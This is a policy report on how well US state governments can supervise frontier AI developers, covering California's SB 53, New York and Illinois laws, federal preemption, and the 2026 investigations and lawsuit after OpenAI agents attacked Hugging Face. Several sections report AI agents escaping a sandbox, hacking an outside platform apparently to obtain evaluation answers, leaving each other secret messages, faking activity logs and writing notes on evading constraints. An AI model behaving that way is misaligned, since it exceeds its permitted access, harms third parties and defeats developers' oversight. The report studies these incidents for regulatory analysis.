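# The Capacity of US State Governments to Oversee Frontier AI Developers

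## What supervising a frontier AI developer requires, and what powers states have

Frontier AI developers train the most capable general-purpose AI models, which write software, answer questions and increasingly carry out long computer tasks without a person directing each step. No federal statute governs how these companies test, secure or release their models. Some states have stepped in, mostly through offices they created for other purposes: attorneys general (AGs, the states' chief legal officers, who can investigate companies and sue them on the public's behalf), an emergency management agency in California, and a financial regulator in New York. Whether these offices can do this work depends as much on hiring and budgets as on their legal powers.

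Three states have laws aimed at frontier developers. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, sets similar duties with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, and gives oversight to an office in the state's financial regulator. Illinois's SB 315, approved in 2026, goes further by requiring an outside audit. All three are milder than some earlier bills. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, the most demanding state proposals failed, while laws that mostly match the companies' own practice passed. The best-known failure is California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024.

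### Which companies, and which risks

Most of the vocabulary comes from SB 53. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained using more than 10^26 computing operations. A foundation model is trained on broad data for general use and can be adapted to many tasks. An operation is a single step of arithmetic, such as one multiplication. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer can't stay below the threshold by counting only the first training run.

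A large frontier developer is a company that trains such models and that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. A small lab that belongs to a high-revenue corporate group therefore counts as large. Smaller frontier developers have some duties, but the main ones fall on large developers.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft. The definition therefore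 excludes a chatbot that gives bad medical advice to a thousand people in separate conversations.

SB 53 does not list the companies it covers. In *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) reported that, by outside estimates, only a few models were over the computing threshold in October 2025, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI. They expected other major labs to cross it soon. A rough count for late 2026 can start from the companies that deal with the federal government on frontier safety. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI have testing agreements with it, and Meta and Nvidia have signed a White House safety accord. That makes seven, though Nvidia's main business is chips, and the true figure is probably between five and ten. Five of the seven have their headquarters in California. Microsoft is in Washington State, and SpaceX,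 which now owns xAI, is in Texas. None is in New York or Illinois.

This is partly guesswork, because outsiders can't see how much computing power a training run used. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year and to consider, among other things, whether anyone but the developer can verify that a model is covered. The threshold is also a crude proxy for danger. Singer and Phillips-Robins point out that the Chinese company DeepSeek's models fell below it in 2025, even though federal testers had found them far easier to hijack than similar American models.

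### What supervision involves

Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* compares AI oversight with car safety regulation. Staff at the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crash-test cars with dummies, analyze and publish the data, and prescribe national safety standards. The agency can order a recall when a car has a safety defect. Supervising an AI developer also requires setting a standard, finding out what the developer has built, judging whether it is adequate, and compelling a change if it isn't, but each step is harder than it is for cars.

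Supervising a developer requires a standard to judge it against. Engineers broadly agree on what a crash test measurement means, but for frontier models the agreement so far is about procedures. CSIS found that state and international rules converge on developers having a safety framework, publishing it, assessing a model's dangerous capabilities and reducing the risks. The rules mostly let the developer decide how much risk is too much and which test would reveal it. SB 53, for example, doesn't prescribe methods, but it requires a company to follow the ones it writes into its published plan, which the statute calls a frontier AI framework.

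Next, the regulator has to learn what the company is doing. A state can pay for access to a released model and test it, but it can't buy the unreleased model that a company uses internally, or the logs that record what an AI agent did during training. For those, it depends heavily on what the company discloses. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Anthropic told the State Department that one of its test models had submitted a visa application through the department's public website in May and 19 more in August. The department processed none of them, and nobody had hacked its systems. Anthropic had discovered the incidents in late September, and it told the department about five months after the first application.

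Judging whether a developer's risk assessment is adequate takes people who understand the evidence. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on agent evaluation, gave the Associated Press the example of an AI agent that books a flight. Older tests checked only whether the agent booked the right flight. An agent can pass that check and still make a serious mistake along the way, which a reviewer would find only by reading the whole sequence of steps. No standard process for this review exists yet, even for simple tasks. A state office therefore can't simply compare a risk assessment with an accepted benchmark, and needs someone on staff who can tell a good test from a weak one.

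A state needs lawyers to compel a developer to change its conduct. It also needs a law that covers the conduct, a court with jurisdiction over the company, a remedy large enough to influence the company, and the capacity to sustain litigation against a firm that can outspend it.

Four capacities follow from this, and they are the measure for each of the cases below:

- Staff means enough people, with enough time, to read what comes in and act on it.
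- Technical expertise means people who can assess a model or a safety test themselves, or at least catch a bad assessment by someone else.
- Access to information covers mandatory reports, whistleblowers, subpoenas and direct testing.
- Legal reach means authority over the company and the conduct, with a remedy that survives a challenge in court.

A government can have some of these without the others. An attorney general may have broad legal authority but no staff who have trained a model. A federal testing center may have the engineers and early access to models but no power to order developers to do anything. An outside auditor can supply expertise that a state lacks, and a reporting duty can provide information it would otherwise have to subpoena, but someone in the government still has to read the audit and decide whether to believe it.

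### The powers a state starts with

States can regulate AI companies under their police power, the general authority to legislate for public health, safety and welfare. The Constitution lists the powers of Congress and leaves the rest, including the police power, to the states. In the classic case, *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* (1905), the Supreme Court upheld compulsory smallpox vaccination as an exercise of this power. The three frontier AI laws rest on the same authority. A state can also stop its own cities from regulating, and SB 53 blocks local rules adopted since the start of 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

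An AG can act without an AI statute. Every state has a consumer protection law against deceptive business practices, and many cover unfair ones too. California's Unfair Competition Law allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, which can add up if a court counts each customer as a separate violation. An AG could most naturally use these laws against an AI developer that makes false claims about safety, such as advertising a test it never ran. SB 53 leaves these older remedies in place. They are less suited to cases where a company keeps a dangerous model internal and no consumer has bought anything.

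Public nuisance law reaches further and is less predictable. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares, such as clean air or a passable road, and governments have tried to apply the law to products. California counties and cities used it to sue lead paint makers and settled for $305 million in 2019. Oklahoma's attorney general won $465 million from Johnson & Johnson over opioids the same year, but the state's supreme court threw out the judgment in 2021, holding that nuisance law did not extend to making, marketing and selling a lawful product. A suit over an AI model could succeed or fail, and the outcome might differ from state to state.

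An attorney general can use investigative subpoenas to demand documents and testimony without first filing a case. In California, the Government Code gives this power to the heads of state departments generally. A company can fight a subpoena in court, but it can't just ignore one. Subpoenas are the strongest tool states already have for getting information that a developer would rather keep to itself. But the investigator has to know roughly what to ask for, and usually starts only after something has gone wrong.

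Licensing reverses that order, because the applicant must satisfy the state before starting work. States license doctors, insurers and many other trades this way. OpenAI advocated licensing for powerful models in 2023, according to CSIS. SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report no later than the day it releases a model, but the developer doesn't need anyone's approval to release it.

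Finally, a state has some power over corporations that are chartered or based there. Delaware charters many of the country's large companies, including OpenAI. In October 2025 the AGs of Delaware and California let OpenAI reorganize only after it accepted conditions, one of which left a safety committee of the OpenAI nonprofit with the power to halt a model's release. No frontier statute then in force gave a state anything as strong. But the AGs had that leverage because they oversee charities and OpenAI began as one. The same approach would not work on Google or Meta, which were never charities.

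### Preemption, and what the federal government does now

Valid federal law can preempt, or override, any of these powers under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause. Congress can do this explicitly by stating in a statute that states may not regulate a subject. Courts can also infer preemption when a company can't obey both laws at once, when the state law obstructs Congress's goals, or when federal regulation is so thorough that it leaves no room for state law. Congress can also choose floor preemption, which overrides weaker state laws but allows more protective ones.

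Each version requires a federal law, either a statute or an agency rule authorized by Congress. A presidential order can direct federal lawyers to sue a state, but it can't repeal the state's law. The administration's efforts so far have therefore had limited legal force. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) lists an executive order, a White House framework for legislation and a proposed policy statement from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), none of which is a statute. The FTC argues that a law like Colorado's AI Act is "impliedly preempted" to the extent that it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. The privacy group EPIC answers that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. The dispute is hard to settle in the abstract because it depends on how much of a federal scheme exists for a state law to conflict with.

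There was little federal AI legislation in early December 2026. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, still described states as acting without a comprehensive federal law. One of the two people who wrote the main House bill, the FRONTIER Act, was redrafting it.

Federal testing of frontier models is voluntary. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology, evaluates models under agreements with their developers. Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements in August 2024 and have since renegotiated them. Google, Microsoft and xAI signed later, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. The original agreements gave the government access to major new models before and after release, but the Congressional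 Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that they did not provide for public transparency. An executive order now has federal agencies write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", and the center has become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

The Associated Press reported in November 2026 that the center receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, that it has no permanent head, and that it has stopped publishing its research on model safety. Two former officials said that the White House had asked the center's staff to report to it informally. The center still produces some work. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes a 600-question chemistry test that the company Scale AI developed with the center and has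 run on about 30 frontier models.

A June 2026 executive order added a second voluntary arrangement, under which developers may give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. The law firm Taft's summary, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, quotes a clause ruling out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" requirement. The White House finalized the details in August but, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, did not publish them.

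The federal government has coercive powers over AI developers. On June 12, according to CSIS, it used export controls to block non-U.S. citizens from using two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. But export controls are a national security power that governs who may use a model, and they create no routine check on how a developer manages risk.

The administration's position on incident reporting has shifted. After the visa applications came to light in October, the White House task force on AI announced that notifying the government and repairing the damage was "not optional" for any company, but Curi and colleagues found no enforcement mechanism or penalty in the statement. In November, officials on the same task force reportedly urged agencies to limit companies' liability for cybersecurity incidents for twelve months, hoping that more companies would report them. Bloomberg reported this,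 and Shorouk News carried the report in Arabic in *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*.

Six companies signed the White House accord in September. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the signatories agreed on December 3 to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum internal controls in place by January 31, 2027. The accord is not binding, so a company that misses either deadline breaks no law.

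## California's SB 53 in its first year

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

The first version of SB 1047, the bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed on September 29, 2024, would have created a dedicated regulator, the Frontier Model Division, inside California's Department of Technology. The division would have reviewed developers' yearly safety certifications and charged them fees to cover its costs. State Senator Scott Wiener, who introduced the bill in February 2024, removed the division that August, shortly before the final votes, in response to criticism from Anthropic and others. The final bill kept a nine-member Board of Frontier Models, which would have approved rules on which models the law covered and how auditors should check them.

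SB 1047 was much stricter than SB 53. According to the floor analysis in the Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025), SB 1047 required outside audits and a shutdown mechanism, and it barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. In his veto message, quoted in KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, Newsom objected that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security". SB 53 has the same limit, since it uses SB 1047's computing threshold and its main duties apply only to large developers.

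After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, and Wiener revised SB 53 to follow their June 2025 report, which favored transparency over prescriptive rules. OpenAI, Meta and Google lobbied against even this version, and Anthropic was the only major developer to support it openly (Tran 2025, *Governing Frontier AI*). The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called the bill "very light-touch". Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect on January 1, 2026.

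SB 53 assigns oversight to existing state offices rather than a new board or division, and the legislature chose those offices late. Wiener's statement in the Senate analysis describes an earlier version, in which companies report incidents to the attorney general, who can also change by regulation which developers the law covers. Amendments of September 5, 2025, a week before the Assembly passed the bill, sent the reports instead to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which coordinates the state's response to wildfires and earthquakes. The final text lets the Department of Technology recommend new definitions, but only the legislature can adopt them. The act authorizes Cal OES to write only one kind of regulation, a rule accepting a federal incident-reporting standard in place of the state's.

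### What developers owe the state

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists ten subjects that a large developer's frontier AI framework must cover. They include how the company decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does about them, how it uses outside evaluators, and how it protects unreleased model weights (the numbers learned in training, which would let a thief run the model). The company must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. Because the company sets its own standards, it can comply with the act even if its thresholds are lax.

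Every frontier developer must include basic facts, such as the model's intended uses, in the transparency report for a new model. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and the results, and describe the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. These requirements do not apply to models that stay inside the company. For those models, a large developer sends Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule of its choosing.

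The word "any" matters because it means that a risk assessment triggers the reporting. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, an analysis from the Institute for Law & AI, warn that such a trigger gives a company a reason to skip risk assessments or do them less rigorously. SB 53 partly guards against this by requiring the company's framework to describe how it assesses risk from internal use, but the company writes that description itself.

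A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours, which could be a police department rather than Cal OES. On the reporting form, the developer has to give only the date, why the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. Cal OES must review what developers send, but the act doesn't let it inspect a company or demand logs. A department head's general subpoena power might allow this.

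Employees are another possible source of information. SB 53 forbids a developer to retaliate against a "covered employee" who tells the Attorney General or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the act. If an employee shows that the disclosure contributed to their firing, for example, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired them anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns.

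SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticizes late amendments for narrowing who is eligible. An engineer who maintains training servers and notices an agent where it shouldn't be may well fall outside the definition. California's general whistleblower law still protects that engineer for reporting a violation of law, but not necessarily for reporting a danger that breaks no law, which is the kind of danger the expert group had specifically warned about.

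### Who enforces it, and with what money

Cal OES receives the reports but cannot fine anyone. Only the attorney general can sue for civil penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation, depending on severity. That maximum is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for a company just over the revenue threshold, and a much smaller share for the biggest developers. The penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers, so a smaller one that fails to report an incident breaks the law but faces no penalty under that clause.

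Because incident reports go to Cal OES, the Attorney General's lawyers don't automatically see them. The act permits Cal OES to share the reports with other state agencies, including the Attorney General's office, but doesn't require it to. An investigator in that office has to ask Cal OES whether a company has reported an incident.

The legislature's cost estimates fit the earlier version of the bill better than the one it passed. The Department of Justice, which the AG heads, expected to need about $1.1 million in the 2025–26 fiscal year and $2 million a year after that, for outside consultants and eight posts: attorneys, analysts, IT specialists and legal secretaries. It said it could not absorb the cost without new funding. According to the Senate analysis, the money would pay for setting up reporting mechanisms and reviewing incident reports, among other things. But the final bill gives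 those tasks to Cal OES, for which the analysis has no estimate. The bill appropriated nothing for either office. It is unclear how many of the eight posts the AG has filled, or how many people at Cal OES read the filings.

Cal OES has some relevant expertise. It placed the reporting portal under its California Cybersecurity Integration Center, which coordinates cybersecurity across state government. People who investigate network intrusions are reasonably suited to assess a report that an AI agent has broken into a server, but less obviously suited to judge a company's summary of whether its model could help someone make a pathogen.

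The state also gets help from the developers. At an Assembly hearing on August 10, 2026, Kyla Guru of Anthropic said that California's security operations center had used the company's models to find 40 vulnerabilities, and that Anthropic was "deeply partnered" with the Department of Technology (transcript in CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2026). The same department recommends which companies the law should cover. Working with the models surely teaches state staff something about them, but it also means part of the state's knowledge comes from a company it regulates.

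### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The law's first public test came in February 2026, about five weeks after it took effect, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first model to reach the "high" risk category for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, alleged that the framework required a model at that level to have extra safeguards against behavior such as deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

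OpenAI denied breaking the law. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the company called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report published with the model. OpenAI interprets the framework as requiring the safeguards only when high cyber risk is combined with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated such autonomy. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored SB 53, replied that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him.

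A court would have to decide what the framework meant at the time of release, which lawyers can argue about from the text. SB 53 excuses a false or misleading statement if it was reasonable and made in good faith, but it has no such exception for failing to follow a framework. An honest misreading would therefore not be a complete defense, although ambiguity in the framework would help OpenAI argue that its reading was correct. The state could also ask whether the clarification was really a material change to the framework, which would need its own published justification.

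The other question is whether the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI relied on proxy tests and the judgment of its own experts, and acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure the capability. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Lawyers can't resolve this disagreement alone, so the AG would also need someone who can judge whether the proxy tests measure long-range autonomy.

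The AG's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation. No case over GPT-5.3-Codex appears to have become public since, so it is unclear whether the office investigated or what it found. Because OpenAI had to publish its framework, a small nonprofit could compare the company's promise with its release and raise the alarm without any access to the company. But companies write these frameworks themselves, which gives them an incentive to keep the commitments vague.

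### Was the Hugging Face attack reportable?

The second test involved an actual incident. In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, with the filters that normally block cyberattacks switched off. The models were in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only outside connection was a service for fetching software packages. They found a previously unknown flaw in that service, moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with internet access, and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, apparently to find the answers to the evaluation. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on July 16, and OpenAI said on July 21 that its models were responsible.

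SB 53 recognizes four kinds of critical safety incident, and three of them require harm that has already happened:

- Unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or theft, counts if it "results in death or bodily injury". There is no sign that anyone took OpenAI's weights, and nobody was hurt.
- "Harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk" comes closer. The models carried out a cyberattack without human oversight and evaded their developer's control, and the definition of catastrophic risk lists both. But the known harm is nowhere near the casualties or damage that the definition also requires.
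- "Loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury" fails for lack of an injury, although OpenAI clearly did lose control.

The remaining kind of incident, which does not require an injury, is one in which a model "uses deceptive techniques" against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. Arnold and Llerena, writing in July, thought it was arguable whether the agents had done this. The agents might have just used every available route to solve the task, and nobody outside OpenAI knew whether they had tried to hide it. In late August, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published its investigation of the attack, which about 700 agents had joined. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that according to METR the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. Faking the logs is much harder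 to explain as an innocent shortcut to solving the task.

The deception must also happen outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI's test was meant to draw out hacking skill on an assigned task, and nothing suggests that it was designed to make the models deceive OpenAI. KQED reads the exception as covering this kind of test, which is too broad. Arnold and Llerena also consider this condition arguably met.

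The hardest condition to meet is that the deception demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena doubt that it was met. They argue that better cyber capabilities raise the potential consequences of what an agent does, but so do most improvements in AI models, and that an attack with limited financial harm and no injuries falls far short of mass casualties. A reasonable reply is that the condition concerns risk, not harm, and that hundreds of agents attacking a real company together while falsifying records is stronger evidence of risk than a better benchmark score. A court could rule either way, but the case for reporting looks stronger now than it did in July.

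Cal OES took the other view. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director, told the August 10 hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold". He testified about two weeks before METR published its findings. In September, a spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable", which is true but doesn't address the argument about deception. Cal OES's view would not bind a court, though it would make it harder to win a penalty for not reporting.

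Even a mandatory report would have given the state less information than OpenAI's public account did. Arnold and Llerena also note that the definition is circular, because working out whether a model deceived its developer, or whether an incident points to a larger danger, often requires the information that a report is supposed to provide. The developer has that information first and makes the initial decision about whether it must report. If it decides that it has no duty to do so, Cal OES may never hear of the incident.

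Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the attack. He may be right, because that bill's definition of a safety incident included a model acting autonomously in ways no user had requested, and it did not require proof of deception. But the incident also had to demonstrably increase the risk of a critical harm, so OpenAI could have made much the same argument that a break-in at Hugging Face is far from a catastrophe.

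### What the state has received and what it will publish

The public can't tell how many reports Cal OES has received, because the filings are exempt from California's public records law. Some legislators don't seem to know either. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said, "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53." Her committee returned to the law on October 27 at a hearing titled *Outcomes Review Hearing of SB 53 (Wiener) Statutes of 2025*.

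Most of what the state knows about loss of control seems to have come from outside SB 53's reporting portal. Anthropic told the August hearing that after the OpenAI disclosure it had reviewed 141,000 of its test logs and found three cases where its models had got into real organizations' systems. Mission Local reports that SB 53 did not cover those incidents either. According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but that came out through an investigation rather than the portal.

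No company appears to have paid a penalty under SB 53 so far. In November, the AG sued OpenAI for public nuisance and unfair competition (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*), both claims based on law older than SB 53. There is now broad agreement that the reporting threshold is too high. OpenAI, which had lobbied against the bill, asked California in August to require monitoring of models during training and testing (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). In September, Newsom told state agencies to recommend ways to add loss-of-control incidents (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026).

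Cal OES must send its first annual report to the legislature and the governor in 2027. The report will contain anonymized and aggregated information about the critical safety incidents Cal OES has reviewed. Readers may learn how many there were and perhaps what kind, but they won't learn which companies were involved. Because there are only five to ten large developers, Cal OES may have to leave out much more to keep the companies anonymous. The act doesn't require the report to cover the companies' summaries of risk from internal use, which are probably the most useful documents Cal OES receives.

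The Hugging Face attack will be missing too, unless OpenAI reported it anyway or Cal OES changes its mind. If the report shows no incidents, it could mean that nothing serious happened, that companies failed to report, or that the definition excluded what happened. Starting in 2027, the Attorney General must publish a similar summary of whistleblower reports. The Department of Technology's recommendations, due by January 1, concern the definitions that determine which models and developers the law covers, not which incidents a developer must report.

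## State investigations after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days in July 2026, and Cal OES didn't consider the incident reportable under SB 53. State attorneys general responded instead, relying mostly on consumer protection law.

### How the states found out

Hugging Face detected the intrusion, reported it to the FBI and made it public five days before OpenAI said that its models were responsible. On August 3, fifteen attorneys general wrote to Sam Altman that OpenAI had been unaware of the escape during the attack. If that is right, even a strict reporting law would not have led OpenAI to alert a state at the time, because the company didn't know there was anything to report.

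Iowa Attorney General Brenna Bird led the group of state attorneys general who signed the letter, which her office published (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). All the signatories were Republicans, including the attorneys general of Alabama, Florida, Montana, Pennsylvania and Texas. They based their account on "public reporting", which meant news articles, Hugging Face's technical timeline and OpenAI's blog post. Some of the most worrying details came from Reuters, such as an agent that had left notes on how to escape OpenAI's internal constraints. The letter describes a single agent, but three weeks later METR put the number of agents at about 700.

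The attorneys general asked OpenAI to stop all internal tests that prompt its models to attempt advanced hacking until it could show that it could run them safely. They had no power to order this by letter. Their demand that OpenAI preserve eleven categories of material had more force, because a company that destroys evidence after such a warning risks sanctions if a lawsuit follows. They also asked OpenAI not to punish employees who reported unlawful or harmful activity.

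It is less clear how California learned of the attack. Attorney General Rob Bonta said in early September that his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start", according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays a Politico report. He did not say whether OpenAI had contacted his office or the office had learned of the attack from the news.

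### The subpoenas

Alabama went beyond the joint letter on August 24, when its attorney general, Steve Marshall, announced a subpoena to find out whether OpenAI had violated the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act (Alabama Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). Its sixteen requests draw on the same public material as the letter, and the subpoena defines the July intrusion as the events described in OpenAI's blog post and Hugging Face's timeline, plus anything related to them (Alabama Attorney General's Office, *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007*, 2026).

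Marshall's office made broad requests to compensate for what it didn't know. It asked for the name of every employee who had ever raised a concern about the safety of model testing, and for all documents on any other incident in which an OpenAI model got into a system without authorization. Requests this broad can uncover incidents the state doesn't know about, but they also give the company grounds to object, and if it complies in full, the state's staff have to read everything it sends. The instructions call for page images with searchable text, which is the usual format for emails and memos, but an investigator reconstructing what hundreds of agents did would probably want the raw logs.

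Alabama has also asked OpenAI for documents showing all the damage that anyone suffered from the intrusion. The state needs these because the attack involved two companies outside Alabama, and neither had sold the unreleased model to an Alabamian. A deceptive practices case would be easier if OpenAI had made false promises about safety to its customers in Alabama. It is unclear what OpenAI has handed over.

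California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena at the end of the month. It covered cybersecurity incidents and risks at OpenAI generally, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The department also asked anyone with information about similar incidents to come forward. Bonta already had some power over the company through its 2025 restructuring agreement.

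Also in September, Bonta and a bipartisan coalition of attorneys general wrote to Congress, citing the incidents at several labs and warnings from insiders, and urged it to regulate large AI models and their developers immediately. Bonta has opposed every federal attempt to block state AI laws, so he presumably wants federal rules in addition to state ones. But the letter suggests that the attorneys general did not think their existing powers were enough.

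### The two claims in California's lawsuit

On November 16, Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and 100 unnamed parties in San Francisco Superior Court. The state may identify the unnamed parties later. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes the lawsuit's two claims.

The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how safely it tested its models and that it let its agents enter other organizations' systems without permission. According to his office, OpenAI gave assurances of strict controls and constant oversight while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. To prove that a practice was fraudulent under this law, the state has to show that a statement was likely to deceive the public. Unlike in an ordinary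 fraud case, it doesn't have to find a customer who relied on the statement and lost money.

The lack of such a requirement matters because Hugging Face, the obvious plaintiff, indicated that it would not sue, and Nvidia agreed to buy the company in September. Politico's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026) reports that a nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, filed its own suit on September 29. The suit uses the "unlawful" part of the Unfair Competition Law, which lets a plaintiff base a claim on the violation of another statute, in this case California's law against unauthorized computer access.

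The nonprofit faces two difficulties. The Unfair Competition Law requires private plaintiffs to have lost money or property, and the group says that, to its knowledge, no autonomous agent has hacked it. The computer access law concerns intentional access, so OpenAI can argue that nobody at the company intended the agents to enter Hugging Face. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". The attorney general doesn't have to show a loss of his own, but he will face the same argument about intent if he relies on the computer access law.

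Bonta's second claim is public nuisance, which in California must affect a community or a considerable number of people. According to IBTimes UK, he argues that unsafe testing has too little social value to justify the danger it creates for companies, public bodies and people who use the internet. He cites other incidents besides the Hugging Face attack, including one in June 2026 in which OpenAI models obtained non-public data from Australian government websites. Agents also allegedly gained administrator access to critical systems inside OpenAI.

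OpenAI's best answer to the nuisance claim is probably that the known victims are particular organizations and that harm to the wider public is still only a possibility. The attacks on power grids and hospitals that the state warns about haven't happened. Bonta can reply that a court shouldn't have to wait for such an attack before it acts.

What OpenAI knew will also matter. In the lead paint litigation, California's courts held manufacturers liable for promoting paint that they knew to be hazardous. Bonta accuses OpenAI of testing "models it knew to be dangerous" in a flawed environment (quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026)). CBS News reports that he also points to nearly a decade of the company's warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks. But general warnings about AI and hacking don't prove that OpenAI knew this environment was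 unsafe.

Neither claim is brought under SB 53, and accounts of the complaint by IBTimes UK, NPR and the Associated Press don't mention the statute. The complaint could still cite it in support of the Unfair Competition claim, since a breach of SB 53 would be an unlawful practice. Under the older laws, the state doesn't have to prove that the attack was a critical safety incident, which Cal OES said it wasn't. But those laws carry smaller penalties than SB 53, which allows up to $1 million per violation.

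### More than 80 losses of control

OpenAI itself reported the more than 80 losses of control to Bonta's office, and IBTimes UK points out that they are not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. An agent might exceed its instructions without accessing anyone else's computer. Bonta's office has been less precise in public, describing the Hugging Face attack as "one of at least 80 cyber incidents".

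The figure from the investigation is higher than what OpenAI had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found, according to NPR. To judge the danger, the state would also need to know how many of the agents reached outside systems, how long each went unnoticed and what OpenAI counts as losing control. Bonta's office says the company has not answered its detailed questions about the incidents.

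In its complaint, California accuses OpenAI of answering the state's subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and a few dozen redacted communications. It also alleges that the company discouraged employees from speaking up about safety. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) quotes the complaint via CyberScoop.

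OpenAI denies stonewalling. It told Myrow (*California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*) that it had briefed the attorney general's office several times and had found no other incident as severe as the attack on Hugging Face. It has also published a technical report and commissioned an independent one.

Both sides could be right about the facts, because OpenAI could have given many briefings, in which it chose what to present, and still produced few of the underlying records that the subpoena covered. The lawsuit came less than seven weeks after the subpoena, which is not long for a dispute over a request this large. Still, if the complaint is accurate about what OpenAI produced, the state had received little that would let it check the company's account.

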